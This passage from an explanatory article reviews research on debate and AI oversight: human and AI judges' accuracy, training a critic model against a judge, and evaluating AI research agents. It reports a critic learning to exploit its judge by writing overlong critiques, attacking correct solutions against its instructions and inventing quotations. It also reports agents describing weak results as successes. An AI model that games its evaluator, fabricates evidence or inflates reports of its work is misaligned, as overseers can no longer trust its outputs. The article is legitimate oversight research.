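The improvements with debate are statistically significant. But individual judges ended up only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had started below it. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% come from groups of fewer than 100 people, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they gave only 28% of the answers.

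AI judges benefited less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite statistically significant), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, which left fewer mistakes for the debates to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

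The format of a debate can also affect the verdict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that judges favoured whichever model spoke second, so they had both models write at the same time. The study only partly supports the idea that truth has an advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but in direct comparisons their arguments against their own beliefs rated higher for clarity and relevance.

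### Training models to debate

Keeping a judge reliable while a model learns to exploit it is harder than helping the judge assess a fixed set of answers. Kenton and colleagues tested the harder case by adding a critic to their mathematics training. The same model played the critic, and in that role it earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

Adding a critic mostly stopped the model from learning to fool the judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy is small. The larger benefit is that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, so a developer without an answer key would not have to guess when to stop training.

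The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned the reward. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained to debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

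The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable again, and accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge had achieved with one critique. Requiring solutions in numbered steps, without a critic, did worse than ordinary training, since clear steps help little when the judge does not check them.

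### AI agents that write research papers

AI research agents already pose this problem. They run experiments and write up the results, and a reader may not know whether the experiments support the write-up.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to invent a new way of training models. The agent's method achieves a tenth of the gain of the best human method, but the agent describes it as a success in its write-up. A developer who knows how well the human method works can catch the exaggeration by measuring the new one the same way, while someone with only the write-up has to judge it by how it reads.

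In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' original authors, who knew the subject as well as anyone could, reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton whose members recorded their own predictions beforehand.

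Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may harshly judge work that departs from their own. The method is also hard to extend because it relies on reviewers who have already done the research, as Illingworth had when he spotted an invented finding in a summary of a paper he had co-written. If agents produce thousands of papers on new questions, most of those papers will have no such reviewers.

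### More judges or better evidence

These experiments may mean that overseers need evidence that does not depend on the model they oversee, and that adding reviewers does little. The results for AI judges support this reading. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed panels, those in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often, and discussion made mixed panels of seven more accurate. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to share mistakes, and that a strong model learns more from a weaker one's labels when the two differ more.

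Adding more human judges did seem to help, however, since combining people's votes gave the highest accuracy in the debate experiment. People with different backgrounds probably make more varied mistakes than copies of a model do.

Other researchers are more hopeful about breaking tasks into parts that even a weak judge can handle. The theorem about debate supports them in principle, and so does the finding that an extra reply made up for a weakened judge in mathematics. But both depend on the judge being able to check the disputed part. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the gap between the overseer and the AI system grew.

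The two views are more compatible than they look. Breaking a task down works when it leads the judge to evidence that settles the question without the judge having to trust either model, such as an invoice, a dictionary entry or a test that makes a program fail. Without such evidence, the judge only has more text to read. That may be why the clearest successes are in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where a judge can test many claims directly.

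Questions about an AI system's honesty are harder to answer. On the deception tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, and breaking the task into parts never produced the question the overseer needed to ask.
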